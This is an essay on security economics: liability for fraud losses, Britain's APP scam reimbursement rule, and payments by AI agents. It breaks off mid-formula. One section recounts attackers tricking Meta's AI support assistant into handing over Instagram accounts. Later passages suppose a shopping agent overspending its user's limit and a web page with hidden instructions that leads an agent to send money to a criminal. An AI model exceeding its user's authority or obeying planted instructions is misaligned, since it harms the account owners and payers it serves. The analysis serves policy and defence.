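When a bank releases money to a thief, the rule that decides who bears the loss also affects how often such mistakes happen. Security economics, a field that took shape around 2000, grew out of this observation. According to Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them do not suffer from the failure.

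The early evidence came from cash machines. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson compared fraud in the United States and Britain. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money or show that the customer was trying to cheat. British banks could usually insist that their machines were secure, so any customer who complained must be mistaken or lying. Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* adds that banks in the two countries used similar technology. Yet British banks suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security.

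Anderson and Moore attribute this to moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the consequences. Staff at British banks knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became careless.

Under the review rule, the British banks should have spent less, because they bore less of the loss. They spent more and got less for it, plausibly because a bank that dismisses complaints loses its best source of information. A bank that loses $200 on a disputed withdrawal has a reason to find out what went wrong, and it may discover a flaw that would have cost it thousands more. A bank that can reject the dispute at no cost may go on buying protection against the wrong attacks. Two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have differed in other ways, but underspending cannot explain the British result.

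### Security that depends on other people

A person who leaves a computer unprotected also puts strangers at risk. In 2000, a typical virus used the computers it infected to attack the website of a company like Microsoft. Anderson and Moore describe the economist Hal Varian's observation that year that a consumer might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk, but not to stop an attack on somebody else. Unprotected computers therefore create an externality much like air pollution.

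Varian later modelled how protection depends on what each person contributes. When it depends on total effort, as when many people test the same program, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does the work and the others free-ride. When it depends on the least careful person, whoever has the least to gain relative to the cost sets the level for everyone. Adding people therefore makes a system more reliable if total effort matters, but less reliable if security depends on the least careful person. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers, and fewer but better programmers.

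An online account is close to the weakest-link case, because a thief needs only one way in. A long password doesn't help if the support desk will reset it for a stranger. Suppose an account has four recovery routes, and a determined thief has a 1 in 100 chance of getting in through each. A thief who tries all four succeeds about 3.9% of the time, and adding a fifth route raises that to 4.9%.

The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied cases in which one party's precautions change how much another benefits from taking its own. An airline may decide not to screen bags transferred from a carrier it considers careful, and parents may skip a vaccination because other children have had theirs. According to Anderson and Moore, the result in such cases can range from everyone taking precautions to nobody taking them.

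One firm's carelessness can also spread through linked accounts. Suppose logging in to either of two online shops gives a customer access to both, and thieves are targeting a group of valuable accounts. Without review, each shop would let thieves into 30% of those accounts, and each stolen account costs each shop $1,000. A $250 check would stop every thief at a shop's own support desk.

A check saves a shop $300 per account on average if the other shop also checks, which is more than it costs. If the other shop does not check, thieves will get into 30% of the accounts through that shop whatever this one does, so the check saves only $210, less than it costs. So either both shops check or neither does. If neither does, each loses an average of $510 per account, $260 more than if both had paid for the check.

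### The party that can prevent the loss most cheaply

Courts and lawmakers can assign such losses to the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost. Moore traces this idea to a 1972 article by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. Suppose a bank can prevent an average of $12 of fraud per payment by spending $4 to check each one, while the customer would need $15 worth of time to do the same. If the bank is liable, it will check the payments. If the customer is liable, the customer will accept the $12 risk instead of spending $15, and the bank has no reason to spend $4, so society loses an average of $8 per payment.

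The party that pays under this principle need not be the one most to blame. Moore applies it to business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into paying a false invoice. The company may have been careless, but it has usually never seen such an attack. Its bank has seen many and can look for unusual patterns across its customers' payments. Moore is less sure about money transfer services such as Western Union, whose staff typically do not know what a payment is for.

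Moore also gives a personal example. In April 2024, a stranger sent Moore a PayPal request for $789.99. Moore misread a text message from a spouse as confirmation that the request was genuine, and paid it. Moore opened a dispute the next evening. PayPal closed it 18 minutes later because it had found no unauthorised use of the account, which was correct but did not address whether the request was genuine. The payment took more than another 24 hours to clear, so Moore's bank could probably have stopped it, but PayPal did not suggest calling the bank in its messages. Neither company refunded the money.

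Moore blames PayPal's lack of financial responsibility, but could also have prevented the loss by asking a clearer question before paying. The least-cost avoider can change during a fraud. Before the payment, the easiest precaution was probably a second text message. After Moore reported the fraud, it was a sentence from PayPal recommending that Moore call the bank.

### Losses when intermediaries are liable

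To test the argument more broadly, Moore sorted the losses that victims reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center by who usually has to pay. Intermediaries, such as banks and payment companies, are usually liable for card fraud, identity theft, phishing and undelivered goods, but usually not for investment scams, business email compromise, romance scams and several other crimes.

| Year | Reported losses where intermediaries are usually liable | Reported losses where they are usually not |
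|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $915 million | $6.7 billion |
| 2022 | $895 million | $9.9 billion |
| 2023 | $628 million | $11.5 billion |

In 2023, losses for which intermediaries are not usually liable were 18 times as large as those for which they are. Moore argues that banks worked hard to stop the frauds they had to pay for, and that many criminals moved to frauds that victims pay for. The trend fits this account, since losses for which intermediaries are usually liable fell by 31% in two years, while the other losses rose by 72%.

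The categories that Moore lists in the second group add up to $9.7 billion for 2023, so the $11.5 billion apparently includes some that the list omits. For the listed categories alone, the ratio is about 15 to one. In the FBI's report for 2024, the same categories total about $12.3 billion, against about $1.2 billion for crimes where intermediaries are usually liable. The ratio fell to ten to one, mainly because reported losses from goods that were never delivered or paid for more than doubled.

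The crimes also differ in how much a victim can lose. The average reported loss in 2023 was about $137,000 for business email compromise and $115,000 for investment fraud, compared with less than $13,000 for card and cheque fraud. A credit limit caps what a thief can take with a stolen credit card, while the victim of a fake investment may keep sending savings for months. Making banks liable for investment scams might reduce the losses, but probably not to the level of card fraud.

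A bigger problem is that people who get their money back have little reason to complain to the FBI. The Nilson Report, a trade publication on card payments, put US card fraud in 2023 at more than $10 billion. Complaints to the FBI that year reported $174 million in card and cheque fraud. If the trade figure is roughly right, the complaints leave out nearly all of this fraud, and total losses may be about as large where banks are liable as where they are not. Because people spend trillions of dollars by card, a fairer test would compare fraud per dollar spent, but the complaint data can't be used for that.

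Moore's ratio is therefore weak evidence for the size of the effect. Moore's claim that banks could do more about scams has better support, since banks can often freeze much of the money when victims report a transfer quickly. A stronger test would be to change who is liable for one type of fraud and see what happens, as Britain did when it required banks to reimburse many victims of APP scams.

### If customers can bargain

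One opposing argument is that it may not matter much who is liable, as long as the rule is clear. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain with little effort or expense will agree on the efficient precaution no matter whom the law holds liable.

A firm that is liable for fraud buys the $4 check that prevents $12 of it. If customers are liable instead, they would pay up to $12 extra for an account that includes the check, and the firm can offer one for $5 extra, which leaves both better off. The check happens in either case, and liability determines only who pays for it.

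Bargaining can work better than making the firm pay for every loss. A customer with almost nothing in an account might expect to lose only 60 cents to fraud. If the firm is liable, it may check every account and charge this customer $4 for protection worth 60 cents. If customers can choose, this one can take the cheaper account without checks.

For bargaining to work, customers need to know roughly how often fraud happens and how much of it the check would stop. Firms with years of records struggle to estimate these figures, and someone opening a free social media account can't see whether a person reviews recovery requests. Bargaining also leaves out third parties, such as a friend whose private messages are in the stolen account. The argument is much stronger for two large companies negotiating a contract than for a platform with millions of users who accept the same terms.

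### Meta's support assistant

In late 2025, Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* reported that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide in a year. The success rate for recovering hacked accounts had also risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada. The recovery increase is relative, so a 30% rise could mean going from 30% to 39% or from 60% to 78%.

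On 19 March 2026 Meta began offering its AI support assistant wherever Meta AI was available. Meta (2026) promised help at any hour with nearly any support issue, typically with a response in under five seconds. The assistant could answer questions and act on some requests, and Meta listed password resets among those actions. Meta had also started using it to help people who could not log in, beginning with selected cases in the US and Canada.

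In the same announcement, Meta said people would continue to play a key role in the "highest risk and most critical decisions", such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta made this promise in a passage about enforcing content rules. It made no such promise about account recovery, where giving a locked account to the wrong person can harm the owner as much as wrongly disabling the account.

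### Six weeks of takeovers

Less than a month later, on about 17 April, strangers began taking over Instagram accounts through a fault in the AI-assisted recovery tool. Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, according to its entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Word of the trick began to spread on Telegram the same day, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. The timing suggests that Meta learned of the fault from the publicity rather than from its own monitoring, but in its letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta did not explain how it found out.

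Meta told Maine that the breach had affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. Reports differed on whether this was a minimum or a maximum. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, said "at least" 20,225. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) also said "at least" in one paragraph, but reported that Meta considered the figure an upper bound.

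The national figure of 20,225 stolen accounts is best read as a maximum. In the Nebraska letter, Meta said it counted 37 people there as potentially affected because someone had reset their passwords through the tool, they had no second login check, and a stranger had probably entered their accounts. Meta called 37 an upper bound because some of those users may have reset their own passwords. If Meta counted the same way nationally, the true number is at most 20,225, or about 460 a day.

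This maximum depends on Meta's records and on its definition of who counts. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot* reports that some victims said the thieves had got past a second login check. Meta's count would have excluded these victims, but there were probably few of them, because the hackers said their method failed on accounts with such a check, according to Krebs on Security. The count also leaves out everyone who had sent private messages to the stolen accounts.

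The attackers also defaced some prominent accounts, and those of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official briefly displayed pro-Iranian images. Meta confirmed that the White House account was hacked but disputed that the hackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

### Whether the AI was at fault

Meta said the tool had worked as intended and that a bug in a separate code path had kept the system from checking whether the email address in a reset request belonged to the account. A spokesperson gave the same explanation in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, blaming internal checks rather than "the AI agent itself".

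After Meta announced a fix, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) that the company had probably blocked this particular trick, but that there were many others and nobody could block them as a class. He concluded that chatbots built on large language models are not trustworthy enough for account recovery.

Meta and Schneier could both be right, because Meta was explaining these takeovers and Schneier was predicting future ones. If Meta is right about the bug, a support agent using the same faulty system might have sent the same links, although an agent might have wondered why so many owners suddenly had new email addresses. The missing check was a comparison between two addresses, which software can do for a tiny fraction of a cent without making mistakes from fatigue. Paying a person to do it would have cost much more.

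Meta was also the least-cost avoider. Users could have protected themselves by turning on a second login check, which takes a few minutes. According to Krebs on Security, even the weakest form, a code sent by text message, would probably have worked. But each user had to turn on the check separately, without knowing about the bug, while a single fix by Meta would have protected everyone.

### Getting an account back

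Many victims first had to deal with more automation. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that people who had lost accounts couldn't find a way to take their problem to a human. CPO Magazine quoted one user who wrote, "One AI stole it and another can't fix it," after spending six hours looking for human support and receiving four broken links in a row from the AI.

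These complaints do not show that Meta had abandoned a good human service. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security called Instagram's human support notoriously poor and said that owners could spend weeks dealing with an automated ticket system. A reader commenting on a MacRumors (2026) article said that Facebook's human staff had rejected a driving licence and other identity documents from the reader's wife, who never properly recovered her account. The AI tool may have replaced long waits more than careful checking. It could have been an improvement for an honest owner who had forgotten a password.

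On the day it learned of the fault, Meta disabled the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled the reset links the tool had generated. It made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before logging in again and told them to choose new passwords. It said it would fix the address check before relaunching the tool and review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

Meta did not list human approval among these changes. If the bug caused the takeovers, leaving it out may be reasonable, since the repaired check will stop the same attack at almost no cost. But the repaired check would not help against the other tricks that Schneier expects. Meta also recommended that users turn on a second login check, which is good advice but leaves them responsible for part of the protection.

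### What users lost and what Meta paid

| | Account owners | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate loss | Control of the account, and possibly of linked accounts | The use of its recovery tool until it fixed the fault |
| Privacy | Possible exposure of messages, birth dates and contact details | None |
| Time | Hours spent trying to recover the account | Staff time for repairs, investigation and notices |
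| Lasting harm | Misuse of private information or of the owner's name | Damage to its reputation and possible legal claims |

Meta has not published its costs, and nobody has measured the users' losses, which probably varied widely. Hackers claimed to have taken several short account names that could together sell for more than $500,000, according to Krebs on Security, while an owner who hardly used Instagram may have lost only the time it took to choose a new password. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had seen. It did not offer identity-theft protection. According to its filing in Maine, it notified consumers on 19 June, almost three weeks after it discovered the breach, although some users had received password reset messages earlier.

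By a rough estimate, human review of every request would have been worth its cost only if the tool handled fewer than about 70,000 requests a day. This assumes that each stolen account led to an average of $1,000 of harm, or about $20.2 million for all 20,225 accounts. If agents had stopped 60% of the thieves, they would have prevented $12.1 million of harm, enough to cover about 3 million checks at $4 each over the six weeks. If Meta bore a tenth of the harm, review would have saved Meta money only below about 7,000 requests a day. The address comparison would have been worth making in either case.

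Users would have to rely mainly on a lawsuit or a regulator to make Meta cover their losses. No lawsuit or penalty specifically over these takeovers appears to have become public by early December 2026, although a small case could easily have gone unnoticed. An owner who lost a weekend and some private messages has a claim too small to justify hiring a lawyer, so thousands of owners would have to sue together.

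MLex's *Litigation over lack of tools to regain hacked accounts* describes a US class action by other users over Meta's alleged failure to help people whom hackers had locked out. The case began before the 2026 takeovers but concerns the same difficulty in getting help.

*Meta hit with $25 billion fine over privacy breaches* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in damages after a jury found that it had exposed user data. Without evidence of a connection, that order should not count as a penalty for the recovery tool, but it shows how hard it is for a firm to predict its share of the losses. The order is more than 1,000 times the $20.2 million of harm assumed above, so even a small chance of a similar one would give Meta a strong reason to check account recovery more carefully. That chance will not affect managers' decision, however,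 if they consider it too small to plan for.

### When the help desk is human

Human help desk staff also give strangers access to accounts. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, pointed out that criminals deceive support staff as well as chatbots. Clorox, the American household products company, describes an especially expensive example in a lawsuit.

Clorox had outsourced its employee help desk to the technology services company Cognizant. In August 2023 a criminal broke into Clorox's network and disrupted its production. In a complaint filed in a California court in July 2025, Clorox alleged that Cognizant's agents had given the intruder access to employees' accounts without checking who was calling. Clorox put the damage at about $380 million, including $49 million to repair its systems.

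Cognizant rejected the accusation. It said Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inadequate. Even if Clorox's account of the calls is accurate, a court could find that better internal defences would have limited the damage.

According to Clorox, a human agent was in a position to review each request and could have refused it or called the employee back. If the agents asked no questions, the review Clorox was paying for had a catch rate of zero. The arrangement resembles the one at British banks in Anderson's comparison, because Cognizant's staff guarded the accounts but Clorox suffered the immediate loss when they failed.

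Unlike Instagram's users, Clorox could compare suppliers, negotiate over who would pay for a failure, test the help desk with fake calls, and afford a long lawsuit over one very large loss. Coase's argument should work best under these conditions, yet Clorox and Cognizant still ended up in court over what Cognizant had agreed to do. A contract between large companies can leave responsibility unclear, and even a clear contract is little help if nobody finds out that help desk agents are skipping the checks until a thief takes advantage of it.

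Neither case supports a simple preference for people or software. A programmer can make software compare two addresses every time, whereas an agent under pressure to finish calls quickly may skip that check. But any thief can exploit the same software fault, so the trick that worked once on Instagram could work thousands of times, while different agents will sometimes respond differently to the same story.

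That variation can make even poor reviewers useful for detecting an attack. If 460 thieves a day had needed to persuade Instagram support agents, and the agents had stopped only one in ten, they would have turned away about 46 on the first day. If a few of those agents had reported what they saw, Meta might have learned of the attack within days instead of six weeks. The agents would have to ask questions and have someone to report to. According to Clorox, the people answering its help desk calls did not ask questions.

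## Making banks pay for fraud, and the problem of payments by AI agents

In October 2024 Britain changed who pays for authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. A criminal may pretend to work for the victim's bank, or take payment for a sofa that does not exist. Because the customer logs in and approves the payment, checking the customer's identity does not reveal the scam. Britain left the rules for most other kinds of fraud unchanged, which makes this the best available test of whether moving liability changes how firms check payments.

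Payment firms must now repay most individuals, very small businesses and small charities who lose money to this kind of fraud through Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer system, or CHAPS, its system for large same-day payments. The sending firm repays the customer, normally within five business days, and the receiving firm bears half the cost. The sending firm does not have to repay more than £85,000 per claim, and it may deduct up to £100. It can refuse customers who did not take enough care, unless a vulnerability made them less able to protect themselves.

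The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers between accounts at the same firm, or disputes with genuine sellers. Criminals can switch to the types of payment it leaves out.

Many large banks had already repaid victims under a voluntary code that began in 2019. In 2023, members of the code repaid 68% of their customers' losses, while other firms repaid 17%. Firms that received stolen money generally paid nothing. The new rule therefore changed some firms' share of losses much more than others'.

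The rule even lowered the share of losses that some sending banks bore. Over a slightly different period, code members repaid 64% of their customers' losses before the rule and 73% after it. If a member could recover half of that 73% from the receiving firms, its share would have fallen to about 37%. Suppose a £10 phone call prevents an average of £16 in scam losses. A sending bank that bears 64% of the loss saves £10.24 and makes the call, while one that bears 37% saves only £5.92 and does not. Large banks also receive stolen money, so the rule gave them a new reason to look for criminals among their own account holders.

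### A fall of about a fifth

The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule for Faster Payments, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The consultancy collected monthly data from 23 firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, and added 25 interviews and a small survey. It compared scams from April to December 2023 with those in the first year of the rule, and treated the nine months in between as a transition because firms already knew the rule was coming and may have started to prepare.

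Frontier dated each scam by when the victim sent the money and counted only losses that victims reported within six months. Otherwise recent months would have shown lower losses because some victims had not yet noticed the fraud. After adjusting for a summer peak, Frontier found that the monthly value of scams fell by £6.1 million, or 21%, equivalent to £73 million a year. Different assumptions about when firms began preparing gave falls of between £5.5 million and £7.0 million a month.

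The share of losses that firms repaid rose from 54% to 65%, and at firms outside the old code it rose from 16% to 35%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a much higher figure, 88%, because it counts only claims that firms have accepted as at least partly eligible. That figure shows how well the rule works for the people it covers, but 65% is closer to what a typical victim can expect.

The number of scam payments fell less steadily than their value. It dropped from 39,600 a month to an average of 34,700, but reached 44,600 in June 2025, above its 2023 peak. Most of that rise came from small purchase scams. Some firms told Frontier Economics that criminals had begun asking victims to send several smaller payments to avoid triggering alerts on large ones.

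### How much of the fall came from the rule

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no control group and instead checked whether fraud fell most at the firms with the most to gain from reducing it. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud, relative to the payments they handled, cut those rates by 52% to 94%. At the five with the lowest rates, the rate changed by up to 23%, and some had no reduction. Outgoing fraud followed a similar pattern.

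Both liability and chance would produce this pattern. A firm that had an unusually bad nine months in 2023 would probably have improved anyway, and one with an unusually good record would probably have got worse. Two other changes also took effect in October 2024. More firms had to check that the name on a payment matched the account, and a new law gave banks longer to hold suspicious payments.

The interviews are better evidence of the cause. One firm outside the old code had expected the rule to raise its annual losses from a small amount to £15 million or £20 million. The firm called this financial risk "the main driver behind the investment", and its chief executive led a review of its controls. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms have a reason to tell a regulator's consultants that they are working hard, but less reason to say they did so to avoid losses.

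Members of the old code mostly described changes they had already planned. One said the rule had strengthened its case for monitoring incoming payments, on which it had previously borne no losses. The evidence makes it likely that liability caused some of the 21% fall, but nobody can say how much.

### Why the industry's figures rose

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that losses from APP scams rose 19% in 2025, to £576 million. In the first half of 2026 they were £316 million, up 22% from a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). These figures seem to contradict the evaluation.

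Much of the difference comes from how the scams are dated. UK Finance counts a scam when the payment firm closes the claim, and victims of investment scams may take an average of 18 months to report them. Many of the investment losses it recorded in 2025 therefore came from payments made before the rule began. When Frontier arranged its own data by the date of the claim, its figures also rose, by 20% from the second half of 2023 to the second half of 2025. Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's figures rose by 21% over the same period. UK Finance also includes international payments and losses at larger companies, which the rule does not cover.

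This explanation gets weaker with time. Purchase scams made up about 69% of cases in the first half of 2026, and their victims usually notice within weeks that nothing has arrived. The 25% rise in the number of cases must therefore come mostly from new fraud. It adds less to the total value, because the average purchase scam cost about £690.

The fall in the first year looks real, but it may not have lasted. According to the regulator, firms closed 6% fewer eligible claims in the first quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025, but they repaid £72.6 million, the most in any quarter since the rule began. Frontier's data end in September 2025, and its six-month limit would miss a shift towards scams that victims are slow to discover.

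### More software and more phone calls

Firms responded to the rule mainly with software. Of the 23 that described their work on outgoing payments since April 2023, 20 had added or improved systems for monitoring transactions. About 15 had changed their warnings to customers, and around 12 had increased direct contact with them. About eight had created a team or hired staff, and eight had begun pausing risky payments. Frontier sorted these answers by its own judgement. Because it counted firms rather than employees or phone calls, the figures don't measure how much human review increased.

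They do show that firms combined automated detection with human review. One code member had 33 AI models that picked out payments for staff to discuss with customers. Another firm more than tripled the number of weekly alerts it could send to its fraud investigators, and reported that the value of fraud it prevented almost tripled.

The review rule explains why nobody hired people to check every payment. In the first year of the rule, about 90 Faster Payments in every million were scams, and the average scam payment was £749, so the expected loss on an ordinary payment was about 7p. Even a reviewer who caught every scam would not save enough to pay for a few seconds of their time. If software can select a group in which one payment in 50 is a scam, the expected loss rises to about £15 per payment, and a short call may be worth making.

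Human review is most useful when the victim believes the criminal. Staff described trying to "break the spell" in calls that sometimes lasted hours, and some customers still insisted on paying. Software can flag an unusual payment to a new partner abroad, but customers will often click through a warning that a patient person might have persuaded them to consider. A bank cannot afford such long calls over a £60 pair of shoes. One firm described prevention of small, one-off purchase scams as "almost non-existent".

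A large bank spent £3.6 million on more and better-paid fraud staff, which raised its capacity by 42%. By 2025 it was detecting 53% of the value of attempted scams before the payments went through, up from about 37% in 2021. The bank also introduced new software over the same period, so the improvement can't be attributed to the staff alone. It said the spending was part of a longer strategy and not a reaction to the 2024 rule. The case is good evidence that a bank with a large share of the losses will pay for human review, though it provides little evidence that the rule prompted the spending.

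Signs of a response are clearer among firms outside the old code, where six of 12 had introduced or changed payment delays, compared with two of the 11 firms that already repaid most victims. Checking a payment before the money leaves also does more to limit losses than trying to recover it afterwards, since sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims from the firms that received the money.

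### What the extra checking cost

Frontier estimated that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting. The £73 million fall in fraud exceeds this cost by £17 million to £29 million. The cost estimate is rough because only 17 firms supplied figures, and where they could not say how much of a cost came from the rule, Frontier assumed 50% or 80%.

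The net benefit also depends on which other effects are counted. If scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the benefit is £18 million higher. But annual losses from scams that sent money abroad rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the net result falls to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain.

Frontier thinks the rule's true result is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without it. This is plausible but cannot be measured without a control group. It is also unclear how much fraud moved elsewhere. Cases involving transfers within a single firm rose from under 2,000 in 2023 to nearly 18,000 in 2025, which is consistent with criminals looking for gaps in the rule. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the regulator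 settled the rule, and they fell slightly once it took effect.

None of these totals includes the cost of delaying honest customers' payments. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before", and another worried about stopping a business from paying its staff. Firms did not supply comparable figures on how many genuine payments they held up. These delays are an important part of the cost of review, and a firm that has to repay losses from fraud but not from a late wage payment may check too strictly. The totals also leave out the distress avoided because there were fewer victims.

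Total repayments stayed about the same because the higher repayment rate cost firms £39 million a year and the fall in fraud saved them the same amount. Some large firms said they would spread their costs across all their customers through prices. If they do, the rule works partly as compulsory insurance, with careful customers helping to pay for the protection of others.

The effect on small firms was harsher. Repayments rose by more than 1% of revenue at three firms. The Payment Systems Regulator said there was no evidence of firms leaving the market, but Frontier mentions that the fintech company Tred left in early 2025 and cited the rule as a main reason.

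Critics of the rule had also predicted that customers would stop being careful. Firms refused about 3% of claims for lack of care, but there is no earlier refusal rate to compare this with. A survey in January 2025 found that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, so it is unlikely to have changed most people's behaviour yet. Some banks still expect customers to become less careful with small purchases, where buyers may start relying on the bank to protect them from bad sellers.

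A stronger objection is that banks pay for scams that begin elsewhere. UK Finance traced 58% of cases in the first half of 2026 to online platforms and 16% to telecommunications networks, Business Quarter reported. A platform may stop hundreds of scams by removing one fraudulent advertisement, while each victim's bank has to detect its own cases. UK Finance represents the banks and wants others to share the cost, but its point about incentives is sound, because the British rule makes platforms pay none of the losses. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) sets out a consultation in December 2026 and decisions in May 2027, including on collecting data about where scams start. Collecting that data would expose the platforms' role but would not make them share the losses.

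### How other countries divide the loss

The European Union has chosen a narrower duty to repay. Under a November 2025 deal between its Parliament and member governments, a bank must refund customers deceived by a criminal posing as that bank. Banks also bear losses if they fail to use the required fraud controls, and an online platform that knowingly left fraudulent content up can owe the bank money. The deal still needed formal adoption and a transition period before these duties could apply.

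Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act of 2025 imposes duties on banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms once the government has designated their industry. Victims can seek compensation from a firm that failed in its duties, but they have no automatic right to a refund. Regulators can also impose large fines.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers certain phishing scams, in which a criminal steals login details and makes the payment. The bank pays if it neglected a listed duty, such as sending an alert. If only the telecommunications company neglected its duties, it pays. If neither neglected a duty, the customer bears the loss. The framework does not cover victims who knowingly sent the money, so it excludes most of the scams that the British rule covers.

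The main difference is that a British bank shares the loss when a scam succeeds, while a bank in Singapore pays only if it broke a rule. Suppose a phone call would stop many scams but is not on the list of duties. A British bank still has a reason to make the call, but a bank in Singapore that has completed the list does not. But the British approach also makes banks pay for scams that no reasonable check would have found. Some British firms complained that they were underwriting investments they could not judge.

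A list of duties can protect human review directly if it includes a human check. Otherwise, making firms liable for the result gives them more reason to find out which checks work.

### An agent that spends too much

All these rules assume that a person decides to pay or that a criminal steals the means of paying. A purchase by an AI agent shopping for its user fits neither case. Suppose Maria tells an agent to buy her a laptop for no more than $800, and it buys one for $2,000 from a shop that does not accept returns. The laptop arrives as described. No one has committed fraud, but Maria has spent $1,200 more than she allowed.

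If the money came from Maria's personal bank account or debit card, the US rule that applies is Regulation E. It protects her against unauthorised transfers, meaning transfers that someone else started without actual authority and that gave her no benefit. But she gave the agent access to her account, and she has the laptop.

The official commentary on Regulation E deals with a similar case, in which a customer gives a card to a relative or colleague who then exceeds the authority given. The customer is fully liable until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make payments. Lawyers could argue about whether an AI agent, or the company that runs it, counts as such a person, but the answer makes little difference to Maria. Either the agent exceeded authority she gave it or, if the agent is only a tool, she made the payment herself.

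So she may have less protection from her own agent than from a thief. If a thief had taken her debit card and spent $1,200, she would have owed at most $50, as long as she told the bank within two business days of learning of the theft.

A credit card would not help Maria much. The $50 limit on a cardholder's liability covers only unauthorised use, meaning use by someone with no actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express*, a cardholder had lent his card to a business associate and, by his own account, told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. In 1978 an Alabama appeals court held the cardholder liable because he had allowed the associate to use the card. Another court could treat software differently, but Maria's bank would have a strong argument for holding her liable.

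Credit card customers can also dispute a purchase if the goods never arrive or differ from what the seller promised. Maria's laptop arrived as promised, so she can't dispute the purchase on these grounds, but she could ask the shop to take it back as a favour.

If Maria had bought the laptop for her company by bank transfer, Regulation E would not apply, because it covers only personal accounts. Business transfers generally come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted. A bank can usually hold a company to a payment order if the two agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. An agent using the company's login would pass that procedure. Even an order from a thief can bind the company, unless the company proves that the thief did not get in through its staff or systems.

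| How Maria pays | Who bears the $1,200 if her agent overspends | Who bears it if a thief spends it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account or debit card | Maria | Mostly the bank, if she reports it quickly |
| Personal credit card | Maria | The card issuer or the shop, apart from up to $50 |
| Business transfer | Her company | Often her company, if the bank followed the agreed procedure |

In every row, the bank pays nothing for the agent's mistake. Maria or her company might recover money from the agent's developer, but that depends on a contract the developer probably wrote. The developer is likely to be the least-cost avoider, since its software could compare the price with her limit before paying. Maria could approve every purchase herself, but she would risk approval fatigue.

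The case is harder if a criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them and sends him the money. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the customer's card or login by fraud. This criminal obtained neither, but misled software that already had them. Maria would say that the criminal started the transfer, and the bank would say that her agent did. The British rule has a similar gap. Its definition of an APP scam requires someone to deceive a consumer into paying, so it may not cover a criminal who deceives only the consumer's software.

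### Who might cover an agent's mistakes

Making banks repay every overspend would also cause problems. A bank can see a $2,000 payment to a genuine shop, but not the $800 limit that Maria typed into an app. If it had to pay for mistakes it could not detect, it might block agents altogether or question thousands of purchases that customers wanted. Some customers who had changed their minds might also claim that an agent had made an error. British banks have a similar fear about false scam claims.

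American Express accepted some of the risk in 2026, when it promised to cover some errors by AI agents. A card company can learn from mistakes across many customers, and has more power than any one of them to demand better controls from developers. It also needs a reliable record of what the customer asked for, so that it can tell an agent's errors from purchases the customer regrets. If other firms began to compete by offering similar cover, they would have a financial reason to keep those records and check purchases against them.

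The British experience suggests that a voluntary promise is likely to help customers, but only to a limited extent. Members of the old code repaid four times as large a share of losses as other firms did, but the code did nothing for customers whose bank had not joined. A company can also narrow its own promise more easily than a legal duty, and if it promises to cover "some" errors, it decides which ones.

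British regulators have started work on the question. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported in October that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) planned a framework covering agents' identity, the authority customers delegate to them, accountability and the execution of payments. In November the FCA updated its guidance for AI agent products that may be offering regulated financial services, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity* (2026). That guidance covers which products need regulation, so it leaves open who pays for Maria's laptop. The planned framework could settle this if it made her $800 limit binding on the firms that handle the payment as well as on the agent.

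## When wrong decisions save the firm money

A British bank that releases a payment to a scammer usually has to refund part of the loss, but an insurer that refuses a valid claim keeps money it should have paid. Human review therefore costs the insurer both the reviewer's wages and the payouts on any wrongly refused claims the reviewer finds.

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $5,000 claim. One patient in ten appeals, 80% of appeals succeed, and each appeal costs the insurer $300 to handle, whatever the outcome. The insurer's average gain from the error is

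gain = C − a(sC + k),

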